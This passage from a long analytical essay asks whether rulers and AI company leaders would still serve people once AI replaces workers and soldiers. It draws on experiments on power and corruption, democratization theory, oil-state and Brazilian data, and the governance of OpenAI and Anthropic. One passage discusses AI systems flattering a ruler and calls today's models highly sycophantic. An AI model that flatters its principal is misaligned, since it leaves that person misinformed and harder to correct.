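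In the longer version of his statement, Herd argues that greed and ignorance caused most of the suffering under past dictatorships. Leopold II wanted rubber, which a ruler with a superintelligence could get without forced labour. A Soviet regional party chief who had promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production for years. Herd thinks mismanaged famines have killed at least ten times as many people as malice has, though he says the ratio depends on which deaths the rulers wanted or accepted.

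In such cases, it is hard to tell whether a ruler didn't know people were starving or didn't care. A ruler who needs those people has a strong reason to find out.

Herd also says that Russian nobles in the last years of serfdom were usually selfish but rarely sadistic, and that some of the worst abuses happened when a noble was close to financial ruin. He admits that everything he knows about the period came from asking AI models, so the example is weak evidence.

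He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99 percent if one powerful person gained control of a superintelligence and could keep it for as long as they wanted. He gives a 1–10 percent chance that both the person and the results would be truly horrible. He also thinks the early years could go badly even if the long run went well.

Herd calls these figures unreliable guesses and says that historical leaders offer "only tangential evidence". He doesn't recommend giving one person this power if there is a better choice. He would prefer to slow AI down, and he defends concentrated power mainly because he thinks letting many people control AI that could invent new weapons would be even more dangerous. In cousin_it's view, other people's AI could usually defend against such weapons, so he would rather spread the power out.

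The 1–10 percent figure depends heavily on who wins control. Herd guesses that fewer than 1 percent of people are sadistic towards most others, but thinks malevolent people are more common among the powerful. If 1 percent of people are malevolent and each is ten times as likely to win control as someone who isn't, the chance of a malevolent ruler is about 9 percent. If each is thirty times as likely, the chance is about 23 percent. Nobody knows the right multiplier. Herd points out that people often gain power by seeming trustworthy and cooperative, but a malevolent person may be good at appearing that way.

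### What a ruler might still want

A ruler can stop needing people without becoming secure. If her police and soldiers were machines, she might have no coalition to pay but still fear a foreign government, or an engineer who could turn the machines against her. She would still have some of her reasons to treat people badly, without her practical reasons to treat them well. Herd's optimism doesn't apply to her, and rulers are likely to reach her position before the complete safety he describes, if they ever reach that safety.

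A secure ruler might also do harm out of a sincere wish to help. She could try to convert gay people or create a "New Soviet Man", to take two of cousin_it's examples. Even if Herd is right that most people wish others well, their ideas of what is good for others could still be harmful.

Herd hopes that an honest AI would talk the ruler out of such projects. His opponent doubts that she would accept an honest AI, because rulers have always liked yes-men, and a flattering AI could help her lose touch with reality. Herd replies that she would have to order the AI to flatter her, and would remember giving the order. But she might never need to give it, because the AI might flatter her anyway. Herd himself calls today's AI systems highly sycophantic and is relying on future ones to be less so.

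One commenter on the debate objected that a comfortable ruler might never begin moral reflection. People often try to improve themselves because something in their lives feels wrong, and a superintelligence could supply endless distractions. She might also first ask it to change her in some other way that removes any wish to reflect. Suppose that each year she has a 1 percent chance of beginning serious reflection and a 2 percent chance of making a change that rules it out for good. The chance that reflection comes first is only about one in three, even if she lives for ever. These rates are invented, but they show why having centuries to think doesn't guarantee that she will become wiser.

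Another commenter pointed out that many people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them, so a ruler might control culture and opinion to protect her reputation. Herd agreed that this was a concern, but he thought the easiest way to become popular would be to give people what they wanted.

She might also enjoy being in charge. In *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) let people in a laboratory experiment spend money to control a partner's outcome, and found that many valued this power for its own sake. A ruler who values power this way might use it kindly, but she might still refuse to give people their independence even when she could easily grant it.

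### Experiments on power and selfishness

The best-known argument for the corruption prediction is Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. History is a poor test of this because corrupt people may be more eager for power. Experimenters can avoid the problem by assigning power at random.

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, ran an experiment with 478 people in business classes at a Swiss university. They made 162 of them leaders, who each chose how to divide real money with anonymous followers in the same room. A leader with one follower could keep the starting payments of 220 points for the leader and 190 for the follower, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 points while the follower lost 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, in which they gained 150 points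 and the follower lost 180. Others had three followers instead of one.

This table shows the estimated chance that a leader chose an option that enriched the leader and left the group as a whole poorer:

| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

In a second experiment, 168 leaders made 15 decisions each. Before anyone knew who would lead, the participants said which option a responsible leader should choose, and only about 3 percent picked the selfish one. All the leaders began with one follower. After five decisions, 72 of them got two more followers, and after ten they could also choose the option with the largest gain.

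Most leaders broke their own standard at least once, and those with more power were more likely to. Among those who had not endorsed the selfish option beforehand, 47 percent of the low-power leaders never chose it in the last ten decisions, compared with 19 percent of the high-power leaders. People who scored high for honesty on a personality test behaved better at first, but power affected them about as much as it affected others. Power had more effect on people with high testosterone.

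Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts, but much of the effect they found could come from temptation. A leader who refuses to hurt a follower for 50 points may agree to do it for 150 without having changed. The timing in the second experiment fits this explanation. The estimated probability that a high-power leader chose selfishly in all five decisions of a stage rose from 20 to 25 percent when leaders got more followers, a difference that could be due to chance. It then rose to 39 percent when they got the more lucrative option.

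Comparing leaders by their number of followers has a similar problem. When a leader chose the ordinary selfish option, a single follower lost 60 points, but three followers lost only 20 each. Some leaders with three followers may have chosen it more readily because it hurt each person less.

A later experiment gives better evidence that power changes how people think. In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) also varied the number of followers and the number of options. They found that leaders with more followers relied less on moral principles when reasoning about moral issues.

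Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the person. In *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues surveyed working adults and ran a laboratory experiment. They measured *moral identity*, roughly how important being moral is to someone's sense of self. When people felt powerful, those with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly and those with a strong one less selfishly. This seems to be because power made the first group less likely to notice that a decision raised a moral question, and the second group more likely.

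If this is right, power may reveal character more than it corrupts it. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review of the research, similarly suggests that power frees people to express themselves, so personal traits may decide whether the results are good or bad. The honesty scores in the Swiss experiment count against this idea, although honesty and moral identity differ. "Power corrupts" is also too simple a summary of more recent work. Looking at behaviour that could not improve a person's status, *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) found that power encouraged helpful behaviour more than status did.

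### Leaders who cannot lose their position

One set of experiments tested something close to Herd's claim about secure power. In *The essential tension between leadership and power*, Maner and Mead (2010) told some leaders they might lose their position during the session and told others they could not lose it. Each leader learned that one group member was especially good at the task.

Most leaders did what was best for the group. The exceptions were insecure leaders who strongly wanted authority over others. They withheld useful clues, chose to exclude the skilled member, or assigned that person to keep time while less able people built a puzzle. In a later experiment by Case and Maner, similar leaders limited the messages that a skilled member could exchange with the others. An autocrat who sidelines a talented general and keeps his officers apart acts in much the same way.

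Leaders whose position was safe did none of this, even when they wanted authority just as much. In their review *Dominance and Prestige*, Maner and Case (2016) suggest that unstable power may corrupt people more than absolute power does. These findings are the best experimental support for Herd. But the secure leaders had nothing to gain by harming the group, so the experiments show only that security removes one motive for bad conduct, not that it makes people kinder or that a secure leader would resist other temptations.

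*Less power or powerless?* (2008) offers some support for benevolence too. It used a version of the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other can punish a low offer by rejecting it. Proposers offered less as the recipients' power to punish them shrank. But when the recipients had no power at all, offers rose again, because the proposers felt responsible for the recipients.

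This result matters because rulers with tiny coalitions are the closest historical examples of a ruler with none. If rulers behave differently when they need no one than when they need almost no one, even the worst dictators' conduct could mislead us about what a ruler with no coalition would do. But the recipients in the experiment didn't expect the extra generosity and preferred to have more power. It would be unwise to give up a vote in the hope that a ruler will feel responsible for people who are helpless.

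### From the laboratory to absolute power

These experiments gave leaders far less than absolute power. The first Swiss experiment took about 15 minutes, and the average leader earned $15.60. The researchers decided what leaders could do, so no leader could imprison a follower, rewrite the rules or stay in charge after the session. A few rounds of decisions also can't show how twenty years of unchecked power would change someone.

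The Swiss leaders did resemble absolute rulers in that even the "low-power" ones needed no one's support. Their followers had no say and could not punish them, and nobody in the room knew who led whom. The experiment therefore shows how people who already depend on no one respond to larger temptations, but not how people change when they stop needing support.

With one follower and three options, about 61 percent of these leaders refused to enrich themselves at the follower's expense, although they could have done so safely. With three followers and four options, only 22 percent refused. The first result suggests that people can be decent even when no one can punish them, but the second is a reason to doubt that most people could be trusted with a much larger prize. The followers were also fellow students, and a ruler might feel much less for millions of people she would never meet.

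### Why the uncertainty applies to both sides

Herd and cousin_it both use evidence from a world in which every ruler needed other people. If past cruelty is weak evidence because rulers had rivals to fear and supporters to pay, then so is past kindness. Herd points out that powerful people usually care for their pets and children and attempt charitable works, but these people also have reputations to protect, and some need votes or customers.

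The pessimistic case has a similar weakness. cousin_it concludes from cases such as Leopold's that abuse depends mostly on how much more power one side has. But Leopold's two countries differed in several other ways, and most parents treat their babies very well despite having enormous power over them. A large difference in power makes abuse possible, but it doesn't determine whether the stronger side will want to commit it.

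People's treatment of animals may be a slightly better guide, because people don't need animals' consent. They spoil their pets, keep farm animals in terrible conditions to save money, and destroy the habitats of wild animals, often without thinking about them. Herd could reply that a ruler with unlimited wealth wouldn't need the farms. The comparison also ignores that most people care more about humans than about animals. Still, it shows that people can be kind to their favourites and indifferent to everyone else.

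With such poor evidence, a 90–99 percent chance of a good outcome is hard to justify. Suppose a good outcome requires that the ruler isn't malevolent, that she is secure, that her AI tells her the truth, and that she doesn't commit herself to a terrible idea. If each condition independently has a 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is about 66 percent. Herd could fairly answer that they aren't all necessary, since a kind ruler might simply tell her AI to make people's lives better. But the forecast would then depend even more on her character, which her conduct while she still needed other people may not reveal.

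A confident prediction of disaster is also hard to justify. The experiments suggest that many people will pass up some gain to avoid hurting someone who can't hurt them back. Very few rulers have been in a position to show whether they would do the same on a larger scale.

When people are uncertain about a ruler, though, trusting her is riskier than refusing to trust her. They can give her more freedom later if she turns out to be kind, but once they give up their power over her, they have no way to take it back if she turns out to be cruel.

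## Whether democratic institutions would outlast the need for citizens

Citizens of a democracy can vote a ruler out, so they don't have to rely on her kindness. But governments have also needed citizens to pay taxes, do the work and fill the armies, and citizens could riot if the government ignored them. If AI ended those other needs, elections might still restrain governments by themselves, or they might stop working once citizens had no other leverage.

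States have existed for about five thousand years, but democracy has been common for only the last two hundred. It spread along with industry and mass armies. Many scholars think it spread because those in power had begun to need or fear ordinary people more.

### Why elites gave people the vote

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) asked why rich people who controlled a government would give votes to poor people who would then tax them. They concluded that the rich did it mainly to avoid a revolution. Earl Grey, the British prime minister who introduced the reform of 1832, opposed universal suffrage and said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". After his reform, only 813,000 people could vote in a country of about 24 million. Parliament passed the next large extension in 1867, a year after riots in Hyde Park.

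Acemoglu and Robinson use a model to explain why it often wasn't enough for the rich to offer the poor money instead of votes. The poor can threaten a revolution only in some years, perhaps during a slump or after a lost war. The rich will promise them money in those years but have no reason to keep paying once the danger passes. If the poor have the vote, they can set taxes themselves every year.

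Rearranged slightly, the condition for money to prevent a revolution is:

y + T × [1 − β(1 − q)] ≥ R

Here y is a poor person's yearly income without help, and T is the most that taxes on the rich could add to it. R is the yearly income a poor person could expect after a revolution, q is the chance that a revolution is possible in any given year, and β is the weight people put on next year compared with this one.

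Suppose y and T are both 10, R is 15 and β is 0.9. If a revolution is possible one year in five, a poor person who is promised money has prospects worth 12.8 a year. That is less than R, so the poor would rather revolt. The vote would give them 20 a year, which is enough to prevent a revolution. If a revolution were possible in more than about 44 percent of years, the rich would have to pay so often that the promise of money would be enough.

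Germany had Europe's largest socialist party in the late nineteenth century but didn't become a full democracy until 1919. This may be because German workers were so well organised that they could expect the government to keep its welfare promises.

Acemoglu and Robinson accept that other causes probably contributed, including changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class. They think these causes mattered especially for women's suffrage. If they are right, democracies have sometimes given votes to people the government had little reason to fear.

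Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, puts more weight on governments' needs than on their fears. Governments that fought wars with mass armies had to persuade millions of people to risk their lives and pay higher taxes, and they offered votes in return. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws were passed around the time of major wars. Factory owners also came to need educated workers, which made tax-funded schools more attractive to them. But von Knebel points out that the benefits of the schools would take decades to arrive, and that any one owner would gain little.

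He doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. This is a weak reason, because people don't need guns to hold a general strike or fill a capital with protesters.

### What automation would change

If AI did the work and the fighting, governments would lose most of these reasons to share power. Robot soldiers that could put down any revolt would reduce R, the poor's expected income after a revolution. Once R fell below y, the rich would not have to offer anything.

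The owners of AI might also have more to lose from elections than industrialists did. Industrialists had less to fear from voters than landlords did, because a car factory is harder to divide among its workers than an estate is among the people who farm it, and a factory's owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. But if most people had no wages and lived on government payments, they would have a strong reason to vote for larger payments, and higher taxes on the owners of AI would no longer discourage anyone from working.

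Von Knebel thinks elites might come to see elections as a burden with no benefit. He suggests that the most stable autocracies could resemble the Gulf monarchies, which provide enough services to keep their citizens fairly content. But he adds that governments might still have to appease their citizens if autonomous weapons became cheap and widely available, though terrorists could buy the same weapons.

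These theories mostly explain why rulers granted the vote, and rulers might have other reasons to respect it afterwards. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote away once people have it, on the grounds that excluding people becomes difficult after they have formed political parties. In their model, the vote is valuable because it outlasts the threat of revolution that produced it. AI could undermine this assumption by making it easy to exclude people again.

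Democratic reforms have been reversed without AI. France gave all men the vote after its 1848 revolution, but new restrictions in 1850 disenfranchised 2.8 million of them, and Louis Napoleon staged a coup in 1851.

Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, is more hopeful about rich countries. Of 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007, half occurred in countries with incomes below $2,500 per person, and none in countries above $10,000 (in 1996 dollars). He suggests that wealthy people mind higher taxes less when they have plenty left. He also expects elections to correct some of the damage from AI, because politicians who want to stay in office will have to help voters who lose their jobs.

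For democratic institutions to outlast the need for citizens, politicians have to answer to voters and not to the owners of AI. Boix notes that the richest 0.01 percent of American households gave 40 percent of federal campaign contributions in 2012, compared with between 10 and 15 percent until the early 1990s.

The income figures have the same weakness as democracies' good records. The rich democracies in the data had human workers and soldiers, so their survival can't show whether wealth would protect democracy without them.

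### Oil as a precedent

The nearest historical precedent for a government that doesn't need its citizens' work is one funded by oil. The *resource curse* is the idea that oil and other natural resources harm countries' politics and economies, and the *intelligence curse* extends it to AI. Companies as well as governments would lose a reason to invest in people, because companies pay and train workers mainly for the money those workers earn them.

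In some ways AI could be worse than oil. Oil runs out and its price can collapse, so a sensible ruler has a reason to develop other industries. People in an oil state can still farm, trade or move abroad to work, whereas AI could compete with them in almost any job. A ruler who pays an army with oil money also still depends on its soldiers, while AI could replace them.

Unearned income doesn't always leave people poor, though. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014 and were each ruled by one autocrat throughout that period. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share more of the money when they feel threatened from below. Oman's sultan came to power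 during a rebellion, so he may have shared the money partly because of a threat that AI could remove.

Selectorate theory gives a related explanation of the resource curse. In their work on institutional change, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that a leader who suppresses the freedoms that help people organise also makes them less productive, and so collects less tax. A leader with oil money or foreign aid, which they call *free resources*, loses much less revenue. They found that when faced with a threat of revolution, governments with such income tended to cut public goods and become more autocratic, while others tended to increase public goods and become more democratic.

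Researchers disagree about whether oil prevents democracy. Earlier studies mostly compared countries with one another, but oil-rich countries might be autocratic for reasons unrelated to oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed countries over time, using data going back as far as 1800. They found no general resource curse. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they judged that at most eight might have suffered from one.

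Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that oil had a strong effect after about 1980. Before the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, which gave rulers much more of the money. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries producing at least $100 worth of oil per person, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500.

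Andersen and Ross also explain why so few countries in the earlier study seemed to suffer from the resource curse. Many oil states had become somewhat more democratic, but states without oil had democratized much more.

These raw rates could be misleading, because many of the new democracies were in eastern Europe, where the collapse of Soviet power mattered more than a lack of oil. But Andersen and Ross found the same pattern when they followed each country over time and adjusted for worldwide changes. Their explanation also fits the timing well, so their later study is more convincing about the period since 1980.

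If they are right, AI's political effects may depend heavily on who receives the income from it. A state that owned the AI would resemble an oil state after nationalisation. If private companies kept most of the profits, the government might still have to bargain with them or tax everyone else.

The studies of oil are mostly about whether autocracies become democratic, which leaves a large gap because the argument about AI also concerns whether existing democracies would survive.

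### What extra money did to Brazilian towns

Researchers can study the effects of unearned money in a democracy by comparing Brazilian towns. Those with fewer than 50,000 people raise only about 6 percent of their revenue from local taxes. Their largest source of money is a federal transfer that rises in steps at fixed population thresholds. A town with 10,189 residents is entitled to a third more than a town in the same state with 10,188. Towns just above and below a threshold should otherwise be very similar, so any sharp difference between them probably comes from the extra money.

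Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2012), in *The Political Resource Curse*, used this rule together with the federal audits that Ferraz and Finan had used to study term limits. They estimated the effects of a 10 percent increase in transfers:

| Outcome | Change in percentage points | Change relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors found corruption of any kind | +4.7 | About 6% higher |
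| Auditors found serious corruption | +7.3 | About 16% higher |
| Challengers who had a college degree | −2.7 | About 6% lower |
| The mayor won re-election | +4.0 | About 7% higher |

Brollo and colleagues explain the corruption with a model in which voters see the services they receive but not the money a mayor steals. Stealing 10 from a budget of 100 cuts services by 10 percent, and voters may conclude that the mayor is incompetent. Stealing 10 from a budget of 200 cuts services by only 5 percent, which voters are less likely to notice. The larger budget also attracts worse challengers, which makes the mayor harder to beat. To test the first part of this explanation, they compared mayors whom auditors exposed before an election with those exposed afterwards. Voters seemed to punish corruption less in towns just above the thresholds.

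Jiang (2024), in *The Political Resource Curse Redux*, repeated part of the analysis with a smaller sample and again found an effect on serious corruption, but no clear effect on challengers' education or on re-election. A second method gave the opposite result for corruption. Towns that received more money than the population rule entitled them to had less of it. Jiang suggests one possible explanation, that officials sent the extra money to towns that were already well run. The comparison at the population thresholds is therefore better evidence.

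At the Growth Lab seminar, selectorate theory's founders claimed that voters would remove a large-coalition government that pocketed a windfall. The Brazilian results count against this claim. Elections limited theft by mayors but didn't prevent it. Although these mayors needed thousands of votes, they seem to have stolen more when more money was available, and in the original study they were also more likely to keep their jobs.

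More money weakened voters' control over their mayors but did not end it. Brollo and colleagues cite research by Stephan Litschig showing that larger transfers in the 1980s raised spending on schools and improved literacy.

### What Norway shows

Norway is the main counterexample to the resource curse. It adopted a constitution in 1814 and universal suffrage in 1913, long before oil companies found a huge field in its part of the North Sea in 1969. It stayed democratic, kept its good public services and put most of the government's oil income into a fund for future generations. A rule adopted in 2001 limits what the government should normally take from the fund each year, currently to 3 percent of its value.

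Norway's record up to 1968 would have predicted all this quite well. Past records were also fairly good predictors elsewhere. Andersen and Ross list eleven countries that were important oil producers in 1960 and remained so. Canada, the United States, Trinidad and Tobago, and Venezuela all had elected governments by the early 1960s, and the first three still do. Most of the other seven are still autocracies. Venezuela had been a democracy only since 1958 and later became an autocracy, so perhaps a long record is a better guide than a short one.

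The version of the resource curse that Andersen and Ross find most credible is that oil makes autocracies less likely to become democratic. Norway doesn't contradict this, because it was already a democracy when it found oil.

Norway's government also never stopped needing its citizens. It still taxes their wages and spending, and the oil fund pays for only about a fifth to a quarter of its budget. Most adults work outside the oil industry. The army conscripts both men and women, and a prime minister who lost an election could stay in office only if thousands of officials and soldiers ignored the result. Oil made the government less dependent on taxes but left everything else that restrained it in place.

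Norway is therefore good evidence that a democracy with strong institutions can survive receiving a great deal of unearned money. It provides little evidence about a democracy whose citizens no longer work, pay taxes or serve in the army, because it has never been one. Other countries have also passed only the easier test of receiving unearned money.

Norway shows that a democracy can prepare for such a change. Its politicians agreed to save the oil money while voters could still punish them for wasting it. A country could similarly decide who will control its automated army before the army is built, while soldiers and workers still have some power to insist on a good arrangement. A later parliament could reverse that decision, as it could change Norway's spending rule, but it would have to do so openly.

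### What the vote is worth by itself

Online debates about the intelligence curse often concern whether people who produce nothing would have to live on charity. Optimists reply that governments collect taxes by force, and in a democracy the voters decide how much to collect. A factory owner's power also depends on the courts and police upholding his ownership. If machines did all the work, he would be no more productive than anyone else, so it isn't obvious why he would end up in charge instead of the voters.

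The position of pensioners gives this view some support. Retired people do little paid work and no fighting, yet they do well in many democracies, partly because they vote. But workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, so pensioners have allies whom the government still needs. A whole population living on government payments would not have such allies.

Optimists also think AI could make formal rules more powerful. Officials can now ignore the law or apply it unfairly, but machines might do exactly what an elected legislature decided. Pessimists answer that the rules work today because breaking them takes many people, which would no longer be true if one person controlled a robot army. Some optimists accept that coups would become easier but think better checks could solve this problem.

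Both sides have a point, because they describe different situations. Voters would keep real power if the machines obeyed whoever lawfully won the election, but not if the machines obeyed whoever was already in office. Voters' economic value would then matter much less than who could change the machines' instructions.

When a president loses an election today, soldiers and officials start taking orders from the winner. Machines could do the same, but someone would have to tell them who had won. If a nine-member election commission did this, a president who wanted to stay in office might need to win over only five members. In selectorate theory's terms, her winning coalition (W) would then be five people, even though the law still required her to win tens of millions of votes. It would be safer to require agreement from several bodies whose members the president didn't appoint.

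An army of machines that always obeyed the law still wouldn't protect everyone's vote. It would have enforced the French voting restrictions of 1850, because an elected assembly had passed them. Some rights would have to be protected from an ordinary majority, and the machines would have to respect those limits too.

Democratic habits might also restrain a government for a while. Most politicians who lose elections may leave office because they think they should, and they might still leave if nobody could force them to. But a single defeated leader who refused could then end the democracy.

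Suppose, using invented numbers, that one defeated leader in twenty would try to stay in power. If human soldiers and officials stop 95 percent of these attempts, a democracy has a 94 percent chance of surviving 25 defeats. If machines controlled by the president's office replace them and 80 percent of attempts succeed, the chance falls to 36 percent. If the better odds tempt twice as many leaders to try, it falls to 12 percent. A country could therefore have mostly decent leaders and still lose its democracy within a few generations. A long record of peaceful handovers would predict a peaceful handover at the next election more reliably than it would predict 25 in a row.

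## Whom the leaders of AI companies must satisfy

The chief executive of an AI company answers to a board of directors, usually a dozen or so people. Voters don't choose her, even though a government may come to rely on the company's systems. She also needs engineers, customers and chip suppliers, who can sometimes overrule the board even though they have no vote.

### Companies as small-coalition governments

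Bueno de Mesquita and Smith group most public companies with autocracies that hold rigged elections (*Holding On To Power*, 2024, an extract reprinted from *The Dictator's Handbook*). A company may have millions of shareholders, but its winning coalition is often only 10 to 15 people, mainly the directors and a few senior managers.

A company's public goods, such as dividends and a higher share price, go only to shareholders. The theory can therefore explain when a chief executive will serve shareholders, but it gives no reason to expect her to serve anyone else. A tobacco company, for example, could treat its shareholders very well while harming its customers.

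Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2004), in *The Political Economy of Corporate Fraud*, tested the theory on 372 randomly chosen American companies and another 91 accused of misreporting their finances. Among the companies not accused, adding three people to the coalition cut insiders' share of the rewards from about 4 percent to 3 percent and raised growth in the company's market value by about 10 percent. The effect on growth weakened when they compared each company only with itself over time, though they had only about three years of data for most companies, and many coalitions hardly changed in that time.

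They also found that chief executives with larger coalitions were more likely to misreport results. Such executives are easier to dismiss, so they have more reason to hide bad news. Companies accused of fraud had paid their insiders less than similar companies did, which suggests that executives usually lied to keep their jobs rather than to get rich. Needing more people's support can therefore tempt a leader to falsify the record that outsiders use to judge her. Auditors can inspect a company's accounts, but outsiders have a harder time checking its safety claims about an unreleased AI model.

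### Hewlett-Packard

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's main corporate example is Carly Fiorina, who became chief executive of Hewlett-Packard in 1999. She inherited a board of 14 that included three relatives of the founders and three current or retired employees. By 2001 it had shrunk to 10. She then arranged a merger with a rival, Compaq, and defeated an attempt by two of the founders' sons to stop it. The merger put five people from Compaq on a board of 11. In 2004 directors' pay doubled to at least $200,000, while the dividend stayed at 32 cents a share.

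A dictator might do much the same by purging the coalition, bringing in newcomers and paying them well. It didn't work for Fiorina because some directors owned a lot of stock. A director with a million shares loses $100,000 when the price falls by ten cents, which is about as much as the pay rise. Hewlett-Packard's shares had fallen from $53 just before her appointment to about $20 when she resigned under pressure in 2005. Within a year, the directors who had led the move against her had also left the board.

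*Board Leadership Successions at Hewlett-Packard* (2016), from the business school INSEAD, complicates this explanation. It reports that the share price was rising and results were improving when the board removed Fiorina, and that she had fallen out badly with Walter Hewlett, a founder's son. Personal quarrels may have contributed to her removal, as well as money.

### People without a vote

An AI company depends on several groups that may have little or no formal say in who leads it:

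| Group | What it can withhold | What could weaken its influence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Research, engineering and knowledge of the systems | AI that can do their jobs |
| Customers | Revenue | Products they can't do without |
| Investors | Money for expansion | Large profits or savings |
| Suppliers | Chips, data centres and electricity | Competing suppliers, or the company making its own |
| Governments | Contracts and permission to operate | Reliance on the company's AI |

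*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The company had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year. At the third-quarter rate, it would take about 13 years of revenue to pay for the commitments, so Anthropic has to keep growing. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had just returned to an operating loss.

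It needs new investors less urgently than before. In November 2026 it sold shares to the public for the first time and kept about $117 billion of the proceeds, according to Zinner. About $71 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after September, so it could pay those without raising more money.

Suppliers have a different kind of influence, which comes from their contracts. Two suppliers, Amazon and Google, together own about 28 percent of Anthropic, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. Suppliers' contracts give them other rights, such as remedies if the company fails to pay its rent. Zinner points out that nobody has shown that a supplier used these rights to pressure Anthropic.

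The US government can restrain Anthropic more directly, as it did with its June 2026 order on two of the company's models. Earlier that year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sanctioned Anthropic under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

### OpenAI in November 2023

In 2023, the board of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. Investors, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no vote on who ran the company. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The other two directors were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, who resigned in protest.

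Altman's job depended on Microsoft and the company's employees as well as on the votes of those four directors. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated the two men and resigned. One signatory was Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman days before. Altman was chief executive again within a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

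The staff as a group proved essential, and Microsoft made their threat to leave much more credible. It could pay them, it supplied OpenAI's computers, and it had rights to use much of OpenAI's technology. The directors could appoint a new chief executive, but he would have had almost nobody to lead. The directors still kept some power. One of the four stayed on the board, and Altman didn't regain his seat until March 2024, after an outside law firm had reviewed his dismissal.

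The letter can't show how much the employees admired Altman. Many hoped to sell shares in the company through a planned deal that valued it at about $86 billion, and his dismissal had put that deal in doubt. Some may also have signed because their colleagues did.

Selectorate theory can explain the result by counting the staff as part of the winning coalition, but few people would have counted them beforehand. As in autocracies without working rules for replacing a leader, the essential supporters are easier to identify after a crisis than before.

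The episode also shows that needing many people's support doesn't always make a leader more accountable. The directors had a legal duty to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of profit, and the staff's power protected Altman from them. Whether this protection was good for the public depends on whether the directors were right to dismiss him, which people still dispute.

### When AI does the staff's work

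The threat worked because OpenAI couldn't run without its employees. If 700 of the 770 had left, 70 would have remained. If the company needed 300 people to keep its products and research going, the directors had to give in. Had AI done enough of the work that 50 people could run the company, the directors might have held out, provided the right 50 stayed.

AI companies are moving in this direction. Citing Anthropic's amended stock-market filing, the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026) reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 90 percent of the code contributed there in September 2026. In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

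These figures don't mean that Anthropic could dismiss 90 percent of its engineers, because more code isn't always better and engineers also have to decide what to build and check that it works. For now, each engineer may even be harder to replace, because each directs much more work. But Anthropic wants to automate the rest of their job too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it tells investors it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

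If AI companies succeed in automating most of their employees' work, a mass resignation will be a much weaker threat. As in an automated state, a few engineers might still be indispensable, but a chief executive could win over twenty people far more easily than several thousand. Control would increasingly belong to whoever had legal authority over the AI and the data centres. That would have helped OpenAI's directors against Altman in 2023, but it would help the chief executive in a company where he or she controlled the board.

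A company that replaced its staff with AI would depend even more on the suppliers of its chips and electricity. These suppliers are few and could bargain hard, but they would mostly want payment. Employees, by contrast, sometimes object to what their company is doing, and they usually hear about it before anyone outside.

### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Before its public sale of shares, Anthropic had seven board seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger loops, explains that ordinary shareholders elected two directors, investors with preferred shares elected one, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elected four. Anthropic created the trust to help balance profit against its public mission, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. In early October one of the trust's four seats was vacant. Its three remaining directors couldn't outvote the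 other three, because the chief executive could break a tie.

Anthropic filed its plans for the sale later that month. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a single new share that the company's seven founders own jointly. It carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, including who fills the three board seats that the trust doesn't. The founders would keep this power even if they gave away 98 percent of their shares, and the company can't dilute it by issuing more stock. The power ends once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

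Public shareholders divide the other 49.9 percent. Anthropic warns them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Their votes would matter only if a majority of the founders couldn't agree, because the founders' share would then follow the public vote. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported that the company wanted to protect its leaders from outside shareholders.

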